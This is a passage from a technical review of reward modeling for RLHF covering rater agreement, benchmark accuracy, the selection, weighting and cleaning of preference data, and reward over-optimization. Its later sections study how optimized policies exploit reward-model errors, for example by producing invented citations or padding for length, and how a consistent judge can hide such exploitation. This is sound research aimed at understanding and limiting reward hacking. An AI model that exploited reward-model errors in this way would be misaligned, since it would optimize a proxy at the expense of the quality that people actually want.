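The top row limits what the agreement rate between two raters could be, though it isn't that rate itself. If the verified label is always the choice most people would make, the formula given earlier puts agreement between 69% and 81% on objective comparisons and between 64% and 76% on subjective ones. The ranges overlap, so people may have agreed with each other only slightly more on the objective comparisons, or no more than on the subjective ones.

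Language models did 12 points worse on subjective comparisons than on objective ones, and people did only five points worse. Disagreement among people therefore probably explains less than half of the models' decline. The gap is hard to interpret, however, because language models had checked many of the objective comparisons before people verified them, which would raise the models' match rate on those comparisons. The annotators also discarded comparisons they could not decide, which probably removed more of the difficult subjective cases and made the rest look easier.

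Liu and colleagues conclude that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", even with detailed guidelines. In some of the conversations they discarded, the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Those responses are nearly equivalent, whereas a non-universal preference is a lasting difference between people. The match rates cannot distinguish these two cases. In early experiments that the team describes as under-studied, mixing comparisons with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as plain-text formatting.

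The team also cites WorldPM, a 2025 study which found that accuracy improves with scale for objective preferences but not for subjective ones. However, among Skywork's own models built on Qwen3, increasing the size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on answers that a program can check from 68.3% to 75.1%. Accuracy on votes by chatbot users also rose, from 65.3% to 70.6%.

### Domains where a program supplies the label

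Those two scores come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests the same reward models on human votes and on answers that can be checked against a known solution. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. Each pair of answers has only one vote, so an agreement rate can't be calculated from these votes.

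For the other part, they had a language model answer each question 32 times and used a program to mark the answers. They dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. As with the contest programs described earlier, agreement on these labels is effectively 100%. The table shows the accuracy of two reward models and of one general language model used as a judge.

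| Domain | Athene-RM-70B | Athene-RM-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79% | 71% | 86% |
| General knowledge | 77% | 68% | 81% |
| Short programs | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| Following precise instructions | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| Graduate-level science | 59% | 55% | 63% |
| Human votes | 67% | 65% | 67% |

Accuracy varies by 16 to 32 points across the five domains whose labels are certain. All three models predicted human votes better than they identified correct answers to graduate-level science questions, even though people disagree in their votes and a program determines which science answers are correct. This is the clearest evidence that high agreement does not ensure high accuracy. The models often lacked the knowledge to tell which answer was right, and more consistent labels would not have supplied it.

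On short programs, some models probably also favored longer answers when they shouldn't have. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer was right only 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges beat 69%.

The accuracy ceiling for human votes is well above 67%. The best judge in 2024, a combination of several language models, reached only 69%, but Skywork's most accurate model later scored 79.8% on the same votes and 87.2% on the checkable answers. At least a third of the 2024 judge's errors were therefore avoidable rather than caused by disagreement among users. If no model can exceed the accuracy ceiling, the newer score also implies that two users judging the same pair must agree at least 68% of the time. This assumes that none of the test votes had leaked into Skywork's training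 data, which the team had screened for overlaps.

A reward model's accuracy in its weaker domains can matter more than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of one chatbot, then collected 12,190 votes comparing the versions. A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted its chatbot's rating better than its accuracy on checkable answers did. The correlation was highest, at about 0.80, when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt. With only nine chatbots, the true correlation could be much lower.

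### Different preferences for the same task

A newer benchmark removes disagreement by stating in the prompt what the user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks that differ in stylistic features such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model is right if it scores the matching response higher.

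The labels come from this procedure rather than a panel of raters, so they have no human agreement rate. But the prompt specifies which preference the model should apply, so differences in taste should cause few errors. The table compares Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3 with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge.

| Domain | Skywork reward model | Qwen2.5-7B as a judge |
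|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.2% | 67.9% |
| Chat | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 65.7% |

Reasoning, which in *RMGAP* means mathematics and code, was the hardest domain for the Skywork model. On JudgeBench, the same model chose the correct answer 82.1% of the time for mathematics and 73.8% for coding. The topics are similar, but *RMGAP* tests whether the model can pick which of four correct solutions suits the user. The question therefore affected accuracy at least as much as the topic did, and "mathematics" or "code" is too broad a category to have a single agreement rate or accuracy.

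Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical and programming answers leave less room for style, which makes the four responses harder to tell apart. If so, this is another effect of pair difficulty. A different domain, writing, was hardest for the judge. Agreement in a domain is the same whichever model is tested, so it could not explain both orders of difficulty.

Some of the errors clearly come from the models. Each prompt had three wordings that expressed the same preference, and the Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three only 58% of the time.

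### The comparisons that report both figures

The table lists the studies, including some described earlier, that measured both human agreement and a model's performance in more than one domain or setting.

| Study | Domains or settings | Human agreement, lowest to highest | Does performance rise with agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HREF*, instruction-following tasks | 11 | 59.5% to 74.3% | Yes, correlation 0.62 |
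| Wang and colleagues, chatbot responses | 4 | Kappa 0.857 to 0.897, after filtering | No on RM-Bench (rank correlation −1), yes on JudgeBench (0.8) |
| Doughty and colleagues, videos of manual skill | 3 | All four raters agreed on 34% to 69% | Partly, rank correlation 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, objective and subjective preferences | 2 | 76% and 81%, against verified labels | Yes |
| *R2S-Eval*, videos of robots | 2 | 85.7% and 86.7% | Yes, but a one-point rise accompanies an eight-point one |

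Most of these results point in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence. With two domains, agreement and accuracy would rise together half the time by chance, and with three, a rank correlation of at least 0.5 would be just as likely. Only *HREF* has enough categories for a useful correlation, and even with its 11, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Part of the *HREF* correlation is also automatic, as described earlier.

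### A test that would settle the question

A decisive study would use the same raters in every domain and train the same base model on the same number of comparisons from each. With about 30 domains, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Each domain should be narrow enough that raters answer a single question, such as which of two correct programs is easier to read.

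Matching the difficulty of pairs across domains is the hardest part of the study. The researchers could not match pairs by vote share, because that would make agreement the same in every domain. They could use the same two models, one stronger and one weaker, to produce the outputs for every pair, although the stronger model might be further ahead in code than in fiction. Repeating the study with several pairs of models would show whether the result depends on the gap between them.

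Each test pair would need about ten votes, with some people voting again weeks later. The researchers would calculate agreement from half the votes and test the reward model on the other half, to avoid the automatic correlation in *HREF*. They would either leave the training votes unfiltered or report results with and without filtering.

With 5,000 single-vote training comparisons and 500 test pairs in each domain, the study would need about 300,000 judgements, slightly more than Metcalf and colleagues collected for their simulated figure. Liu and colleagues estimate that their annotated comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those prices, the judgements would cost $30,000 to $210,000, and more if the domains required specialists.

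The researchers could also use the repeated votes to estimate each domain's accuracy ceiling and the fraction of the gap between chance and that ceiling that the model had closed. If accuracy rose with agreement but this fraction stayed the same, agreement would matter only because it limits the best possible score. If the fraction rose too, preferences with low agreement would also be harder to learn from a given amount of data. Training on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 comparisons would then help show whether random disagreement was the cause, since its effect should shrink as the data grow.

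## Choosing training comparisons by agreement and the effect on generalization

Agreement also varies from pair to pair within a domain, so developers can use it to choose which comparisons to train on. In most experiments, training a reward model on only the clearest pairs worked less well than training it on a mixture, which is surprising if high agreement marks preferences that are easy to learn. Removing or discounting the least reliable pairs usually did help.

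### Why clear pairs can teach little

Suppose people give an answer 2 points for being accurate and 1 point for being fluent. An answer with both qualities beats an answer with neither by 3 points, so 95% of people choose it. An accurate but clumsy answer beats a fluent but wrong one by 1 point, so 73% choose it.

A developer who trains only on pairs where 95% of raters chose the same answer learns that accuracy and fluency are worth 3 points together, but not how many each is worth. A model that gives all 3 points to fluency fits those pairs perfectly, but then scores a fluent wrong answer above an accurate, less fluent one. This is a real risk because fluency is usually easier to detect than accuracy. Only pairs in which the two qualities conflict show how people weigh one against the other, and raters disagree more about those.

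Close pairs have the opposite problem, because their labels are unreliable. Let *q* be the favorite's vote share and *s* the probability that the reward model currently gives to the favorite. A vote for the favorite pushes the margin up by 1 − *s*, and a vote against it pushes the margin down by *s*. The average push per vote is therefore

q(1 − s) − (1 − q)s = q − s

How much a model learns from a pair depends on how far its current prediction is from the vote share, so agreement alone cannot determine the pair's value. If raters split 95 to 5 and the model already gives the favorite a 90% chance, the average push is only 0.05. If they split 60 to 40 and the model gives the favorite a 30% chance, the average push is 0.30.

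This helps explain why researchers disagree about which pairs to select. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs whose two responses receive nearly equal implicit rewards from the chatbot, because each label on such a pair changes the chatbot a lot. But if raters are also evenly split, the changes cancel out. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), chatbots trained on sets of 5,000 pairs had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public chatbot test, when the pairs had larger score gaps. The paper still argues for keeping the difficult pairs and training on the easier ones first.

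*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) combines the two ideas by selecting pairs that a reward model separates widely but the chatbot does not yet. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on these pairs more often than on pairs selected by a plain margin. The best selection also depends on the size of the model being trained. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones benefited from a higher proportion of difficult pairs.

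### Four training sets of summaries

Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of agreement using the comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs with more than one rater. The first set had the pairs with the highest agreement, the second had those with the lowest, the third had pairs with a spread of agreement levels, and the fourth had pairs chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and measured each model's accuracy on 1,267 other pairs.

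The model trained on the spread set learned fastest and reached the highest held-out accuracy. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The random set closely resembled the spread set because relatively few pairs had repeated votes to choose from. Mixed training data may also have had an advantage on the test, since the test pairs were a random sample.

To test transfer, Gooding and Mansoor had the same models score news summaries that experts had already rated. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between each model's ranking and the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column averages the other four. The figures are for the most accurate version of each model.

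| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasize that the model trained on the spread set did best on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly. They also suggest that training on high-agreement pairs may teach superficial features. But the model trained on those pairs was the best at recognizing factual consistency, which is not a superficial feature, and its average equaled that of the model trained on the spread set.

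The random and spread sets had correlations for consistency of 0.69 and 0.35, even though their mixtures of agreement were similar. This suggests that much of the variation in the table comes from which 2,000 pairs happened to be in each set. The shortfall for the lowest-agreement set is too large and too broad to be explained this way.

Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a small summarizer and scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. The spread set gave the highest scores before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set did not improve scores on two of the three versions of ROUGE. However, ROUGE is a weak basis for deciding which reward model was best, because it matched the experts' ratings of news summaries less well than three of the four reward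 models did, with average correlations between 0.19 and 0.43.

Metcalf and colleagues' simulated figure, described earlier, also learned least from the pairs with the lowest agreement, and it usually learned more from random pairs than from those with the highest agreement.

### Agreement as a sign of strength

A developer can also keep pairs at different levels of agreement and teach the model which preferences are stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) did this with MultiPref, a dataset with four votes on each pair of chatbot responses. The method puts comparisons into small groups and ranks the comparisons within each group by agreement. The model then learns to score each preferred response above the other response in its pair, by a larger margin where more raters agreed.

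For a group of two, let *m*₁ be the margin on the pair with higher agreement and *m*₂ the margin on the other. The loss is

L = −log[e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂ + 1)] − log[e^m₂ / (e^m₂ + 1)]

If the margins are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72. If they are 1 and 2, it rises to 1.53, although the model still picks the preferred response in both pairs. The ordinary loss would total 0.44 in either case. A comparison in a group by itself gets the ordinary loss, so developers can also include pairs with only one vote.

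Over 30 training runs, ranking by agreement raised accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons. It also raised the average score on RewardBench 2, an outside test, by 3.0 percentage points. The method matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs.

In a control experiment, random rankings also improved accuracy on MultiPref compared with the standard three passes through the data, probably because the new loss reduced overfitting. But they did not improve the score on RewardBench 2, so the improvement on new data depended on real information about agreement. This is the best evidence from these studies that agreement between people can help a reward model generalize.

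Other signs of preference strength worked less well. Using raters' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time was not useful, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest it was misleading because raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions.

The study did not use these reward models to train chatbots. It did train policies for simulated control tasks, but it measured preference strength there by the simulator's reward instead of human agreement, and many of the improvements were within the margin of error. It also leaves open whether four votes on one pair are more useful than single votes on four pairs, which would cost about the same.

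### Reward margins in place of votes

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so researchers often estimate agreement from the margins of a reward model they have already trained. A large positive margin suggests a clear preference, and a negative one means the model scores the rejected response higher.

Wang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's training comparisons by their average margin across ten reward models, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The two tenths with the lowest margins produced models less accurate than guessing on held-out pairs, and the next two produced models with about 50% accuracy. The other six produced much more accurate models, but the tenth with the largest margins did not produce the best one.

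The result for the lowest margins comes partly from the method. Sorting by margin groups together the labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained on them should learn the opposite pattern, whether they are mistakes or minority preferences.

The result for pairs with the largest margins supports the concern about easy pairs. Training loss on these pairs quickly fell to nearly zero, while loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns. Label smoothing improved its accuracy considerably by slowing the growth of the model's margins.

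They also trained reward models on the full data after flipping or smoothing the suspect labels. On the original held-out labels, these models were less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. On labels from GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed, they did better overall and their accuracy was more stable. The case for correcting the labels therefore depends on trusting GPT-4's labels over the crowdworkers'. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward models gave much better answers to harmful prompts, according to GPT-4, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

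In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler filter. They train a reward model on all the data and keep the pairs where the size of its margin is largest. The filter ignores whether the model agrees with the label, so it can keep a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts.

To check that margins reflect agreement, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the top 20% by margin, but on less than 40% of those in the bottom 20%. This shows that margins predict GPT-4's consistency, but not necessarily agreement between people.

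Filtering left the reward model's held-out accuracy about the same but raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the chosen response. That average can rise just because the margins grow, which is expected after training on clear pairs. The chatbots provide better evidence. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to the chosen responses in the dataset.

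| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes inflates the last two win rates for both random and filtered subsets, but the filtered subsets still won by 6 to 9 points. Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can therefore produce chatbots of different quality. Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering eventually hurts because the model learns an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs, which fits the example of accuracy and fluency.

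Their mathematical argument for dropping close pairs is weaker. It concerns the difference between the loss from one label and the average loss over many votes. When the label picks the favorite, this difference for one pair is (1 − *q*) times the margin, where *q* is the favorite's share of the votes. Lin and colleagues average these two factors separately, although both depend on how clear the pair is. Multiplying them for each pair, and assuming that the margin matches the vote share, gives a difference that is largest when *q* is about 78% and zero for an even pair, so the closest pairs do no harm by this measure.

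### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They trained a chatbot directly on each cleaned dataset with DPO, so the benchmark evaluates the trained chatbot rather than a reward model's held-out accuracy.

The most successful method used six public reward models as a committee and removed every pair on which most of them contradicted the label. The table compares it with some alternatives by the average score that another reward model gave the chatbots' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

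| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels on those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs with the lowest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove pairs whose labels GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

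Committee removal had the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Yeh and Li also report how often each chatbot won or tied against one trained on uncleaned data, but this rate is harder to interpret because counting ties puts it above 50% even when the two chatbots are equally good. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods exceeded 50%, although ten lowered the average score.

The benefit of removing pairs depended on the dataset. When the team repeated the test with four other language models, committee removal raised the average score in all eight cases on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had already filtered HelpSteer2 by agreement, which probably left fewer bad labels to remove. A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, which may contain less random disagreement than crowdworkers' choices.

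Yeh and Li put the best proportion of pairs to remove at 20–30%, but their results for removal by margin don't support a single figure. On UltraFeedback, removing 10% of pairs gave a lower average score than the uncleaned data, and each additional 10% lowered it further.

Removing pairs gave a higher score than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. The researchers read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had disputed. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, and flipping a label cannot fix a pair in which neither response is useful.

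Flipping labels may work if the filter is accurate enough. For Skywork's reward models, Liu and colleagues used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its flips. With one older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. If people's judgements are correct, then by the flip formula given earlier, a label that is right 57% of the time is worth about 2% as much as a certain one for finding the favorite in a close pair, and a label that is right 92% of the time is worth about 70% as much. Removing doubtful pairs is therefore safer than flipping them unless developers have checked the filter against people's judgements.

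The committee's success may also be partly circular, because it favors preferences that public reward models share, and another reward model then scored the results. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o's judgments and human ones, but they compared only 50 examples from a large set of results.

### Labels from a weak model

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replaced most of the human labels altogether. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human comparisons and had it label the remaining pairs. They then used its labels to train larger chatbots, either keeping only those with the largest margins or weighting each one by

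w = 2σ(margin) − 1

This weight is the lead in vote share that the small model predicts for the favorite. A pair with a predicted split of 95–5 gets a weight of 0.9, a 60–40 pair gets 0.2, and an even pair gets 0.

The small models matched people's choices only 63–69% of the time, but chatbots trained on the 30% of labels the models were most confident in did better than those trained on the human labels for the same pool of pairs. With weighting, they beat chatbots trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. One explanation is that the small models combined many raters' choices, so their most confident labels may be more reliable than a single person's choice.

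The researchers measured only the final policy, by counting how often a reward model scored its answers higher than the chatbot's answers from before preference training. The starting chatbots also differed, because each had learned to imitate the responses its own labels favored. If each chatbot was compared with its own starting point, a weaker start would make the gain look larger. Each result comes from a single training run.

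The comparison between weighting and filtering is more reliable, because both methods used the same small model's labels. Weighting won in all six tests, averaging 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping the top 30% of pairs and 67.5% for keeping the top 40%. A gentler weight that never fell below one half averaged 69.4% in the three tests that included both weights, compared with 72.7% for the one above. The advantage therefore came from discounting doubtful pairs heavily, as well as from keeping more data.

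### Discarding, weighting or mixing

The studies that favor discarding pairs are compatible with those that favor mixed data, because the filtering methods involved remove different things. Filtering with a committee of reward models removes labels that are probably wrong. Selecting only high-agreement pairs also removes correctly labeled pairs that show how people weigh one quality against another. Discarding is therefore most useful for noisy data and for labels that several judges contradict, but there is little support for a general rule of keeping only the clearest pairs.

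For the remaining pairs, the evidence favors weighting. Afzali and colleagues found that it worked better than filtering, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that using agreement to rank preferences worked better than treating all pairs alike. Weighting also avoids a problem with cutoffs when there are few votes. Four raters will be unanimous on a 60–40 pair about 16% of the time, so a set of unanimous pairs will include some close ones.

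With four votes per pair, the same weight would be 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.5 for a three-to-one vote and 0 for a tie. None of these studies tested this weighting with human votes. Training on every vote instead of the majority label is simpler. The margin then stops growing once it matches the vote share, whereas weighting the majority label would only slow its growth.

Both methods could still make a reward model worse for people with unusual preferences. Lasting differences between groups of raters also produce close votes, and discounting those pairs would reduce what the model learns about either group's preferences. These experiments measured transfer to new prompts and new kinds of text, but not to raters whose preferences differed from the majority's.

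## How disagreement and shared bias leave a reward model open to exploitation

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model scores outputs that other systems have already produced. Once a developer trains a policy against the reward model, the policy produces the outputs, and training favors whatever scores highest. Over-optimization means pushing the reward score up until the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

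Noisy labels and shared bias both make a reward model easier to exploit. Noisy labels lead to more errors in the model's scores that the policy can exploit, and the model also learns any bias that all the raters share. Agreement between raters falls when labels are noisy, but it can stay high when raters share a bias.

### How selection finds the errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw, such as an invented citation, that makes the reward model score it above every ordinary response. A random pair includes such a response 0.2% of the time, so the error lowers preference accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-16 selection will choose a response with this flaw 1.6% of the time, best-of-64 6% and best-of-1,000 63%.

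Reinforcement learning can turn a rare reward model error into the policy's usual behavior. When the policy happens to produce a response that the reward model overrates, the high score makes similar responses more likely in the next round, and those score highly too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore argues that a reward model must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will push the policy toward. Raters have usually compared few outputs from those parts.

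Ordinary errors also matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. When selection raises the score, the share of the increase that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, the reward model picks the better output in 75% of pairs, but only half of any increase in its score reflects better quality. Quality still rises with the score in this statistical model. It can fall only if the errors behave differently at the extremes. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.

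### Over-optimization with perfectly consistent labels

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

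best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. In best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The team fitted this formula to results for N up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

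Chatbots trained directly on comparisons show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their win rates as judged by GPT-4.

The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no disagreement. Perfect agreement therefore does not prevent over-optimization. A proxy trained on a limited number of consistent labels still has to extrapolate to unfamiliar outputs, and optimization selects the outputs it scores too high.

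Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons, *M*, to this picture. For a simplified model, they prove that the largest achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting policy adds risk without adding benefit. More data helps slowly, since a developer would have to square the number of comparisons to raise the gain by 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed this curve closely, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

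The team also tested noisy labels, drawing each one from the Bradley-Terry model so that flips were most common on close pairs. This changed 33.6% of the labels. By the formula given earlier, two raters who chose this way would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, which is typical for helpfulness. The peak gain still followed the same curve, with a slightly looser fit. So disagreement over close pairs seems to slow progress without stopping it. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak, and a developer with only the proxy's scores cannot tell when to stop optimizing.

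### Wu's experiment with flipped labels

Wu tested how many training labels can be randomly flipped before a reward model stops being useful for selection. He trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He left the test labels unchanged.

The table gives the smaller model's loss of accuracy and the correlation between a response's length and its reward. The last column estimates how often two raters would agree if their agreement started at Anthropic's 63% and each then made random errors at the stated rate.

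| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Correlation of length and reward | Estimated agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 | 58% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 | 55% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 | 52% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 | 50% |

When 10% of labels are flipped, accuracy falls by less than one point while agreement falls by about five. Agreement is the more sensitive warning of random errors, provided the developer has some idea of what the agreement rate should be. Wu argues that the usual accuracy test would miss the damage, but in practice it would miss less than his figures suggest, because a developer's test labels come from the same raters and contain the same kind of errors. If 10% of the test labels were flipped too, measured accuracy would drop from about 67% to 63%. The developer would still have no accuracy figure from error-free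 labels to compare this with.

The average reward margin shrank much faster than accuracy did. It halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Wu treats this as a loss of half the reward signal, but random flips shrink margins even when the order of the outputs stays the same. In a reward model that matched the vote shares exactly, 25% flips would halve the margin on a close pair, and 19% would halve it on a pair that raters split 90 to 10. A halved margin is therefore roughly what flips at these rates should produce, and it does not show that the model ranks outputs worse.

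How often the model changed its choice is a better sign of harm. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model chose differently on 11% of test pairs from the one trained without flips. Accuracy fell only slightly, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. On most of these pairs, the original model was presumably barely better than chance, and retraining it on the same unflipped labels might have changed some of its choices too.

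Wu also reports that reliance on length grew from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.39 with 50% flipped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% flipped and was 0.15 with 50% flipped. The rise at 30% suggests that noisy labels can push a model toward simple features. At 50%, the labels carry no information and a model cannot learn a preference for length from them, so any remaining tendency to rank responses by length must come from the network itself or from chance.

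#### Flipping close pairs

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips.

This matters because raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also notes. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and a model can learn that pattern. Raters who are unsure about close pairs would reverse at most about half of those labels. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels imitate this uncertainty, and the proxies trained on them kept improving with more data.

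The result is also surprising, because the label on a nearly even pair is close to a coin toss. Reversing it should do little harm, whereas reversing the clearest labels should teach the model the opposite of what people want. Until someone repeats the test, the result only weakly supports the idea that mistakes on close pairs are the most dangerous.

#### Best-of-N selection with flipped labels

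Finally, Wu used the reward models to choose among responses. A chatbot generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the selected responses. When the selecting model was also trained on unflipped labels, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% selection was no better than picking at random.

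Every reward model's top score nevertheless rose as N grew. This happens with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first 32, even if the numbers are random. A rising proxy score is therefore not evidence of improvement.

The experiment has two limits. The judge was itself a reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels, so any mistakes or biases in those labels counted as quality. Also, with 50% of the labels flipped, selection only stopped helping, which is less harmful than the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Wu did not train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, where the errors might have done more damage.

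### Do raters have to vary for over-optimization to appear?

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback cheaply, provides evidence that inconsistent raters make over-optimization worse. Its developers collected comparisons from three sources, trained reward models on each, and optimized chatbots against those models.

| Source of comparisons | Typical disagreement with a majority of three | Did win rates eventually fall? |
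|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of choices flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 0.10 | No |

The middle column shows how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source. GPT-4 matched people's majority choices 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). So the sources differed mainly in consistency, and only the inconsistent ones led to over-optimization. Over-optimization was strongest with both varied raters and random flips, and it also seemed to appear with flips alone.

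Random flips can have this effect even though they favor neither output on average. A reward model trained on noisy labels fits less well overall, and its errors may grow as the chatbot moves away from the responses that raters compared, unlike the independent noise in Gao and colleagues' formula.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that quality can fall even when the labels are perfectly consistent. The most likely explanation is that consistent labels delay the peak in quality. *AlpacaFarm* used a 7-billion-parameter language model, larger than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, so with consistent labels, quality might have started to fall only after more optimization than anyone tried.

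The GPT-4 result also depends on who was judging. GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so any bias it had would have raised the win rate. A perfectly consistent rater can therefore hide exploitation as well as prevent it. When GPT-4 judged, choosing the best of 1,024 responses worked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels and human judges, reinforcement learning did better, winning 55.1% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1,024.

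### Biases that raters share

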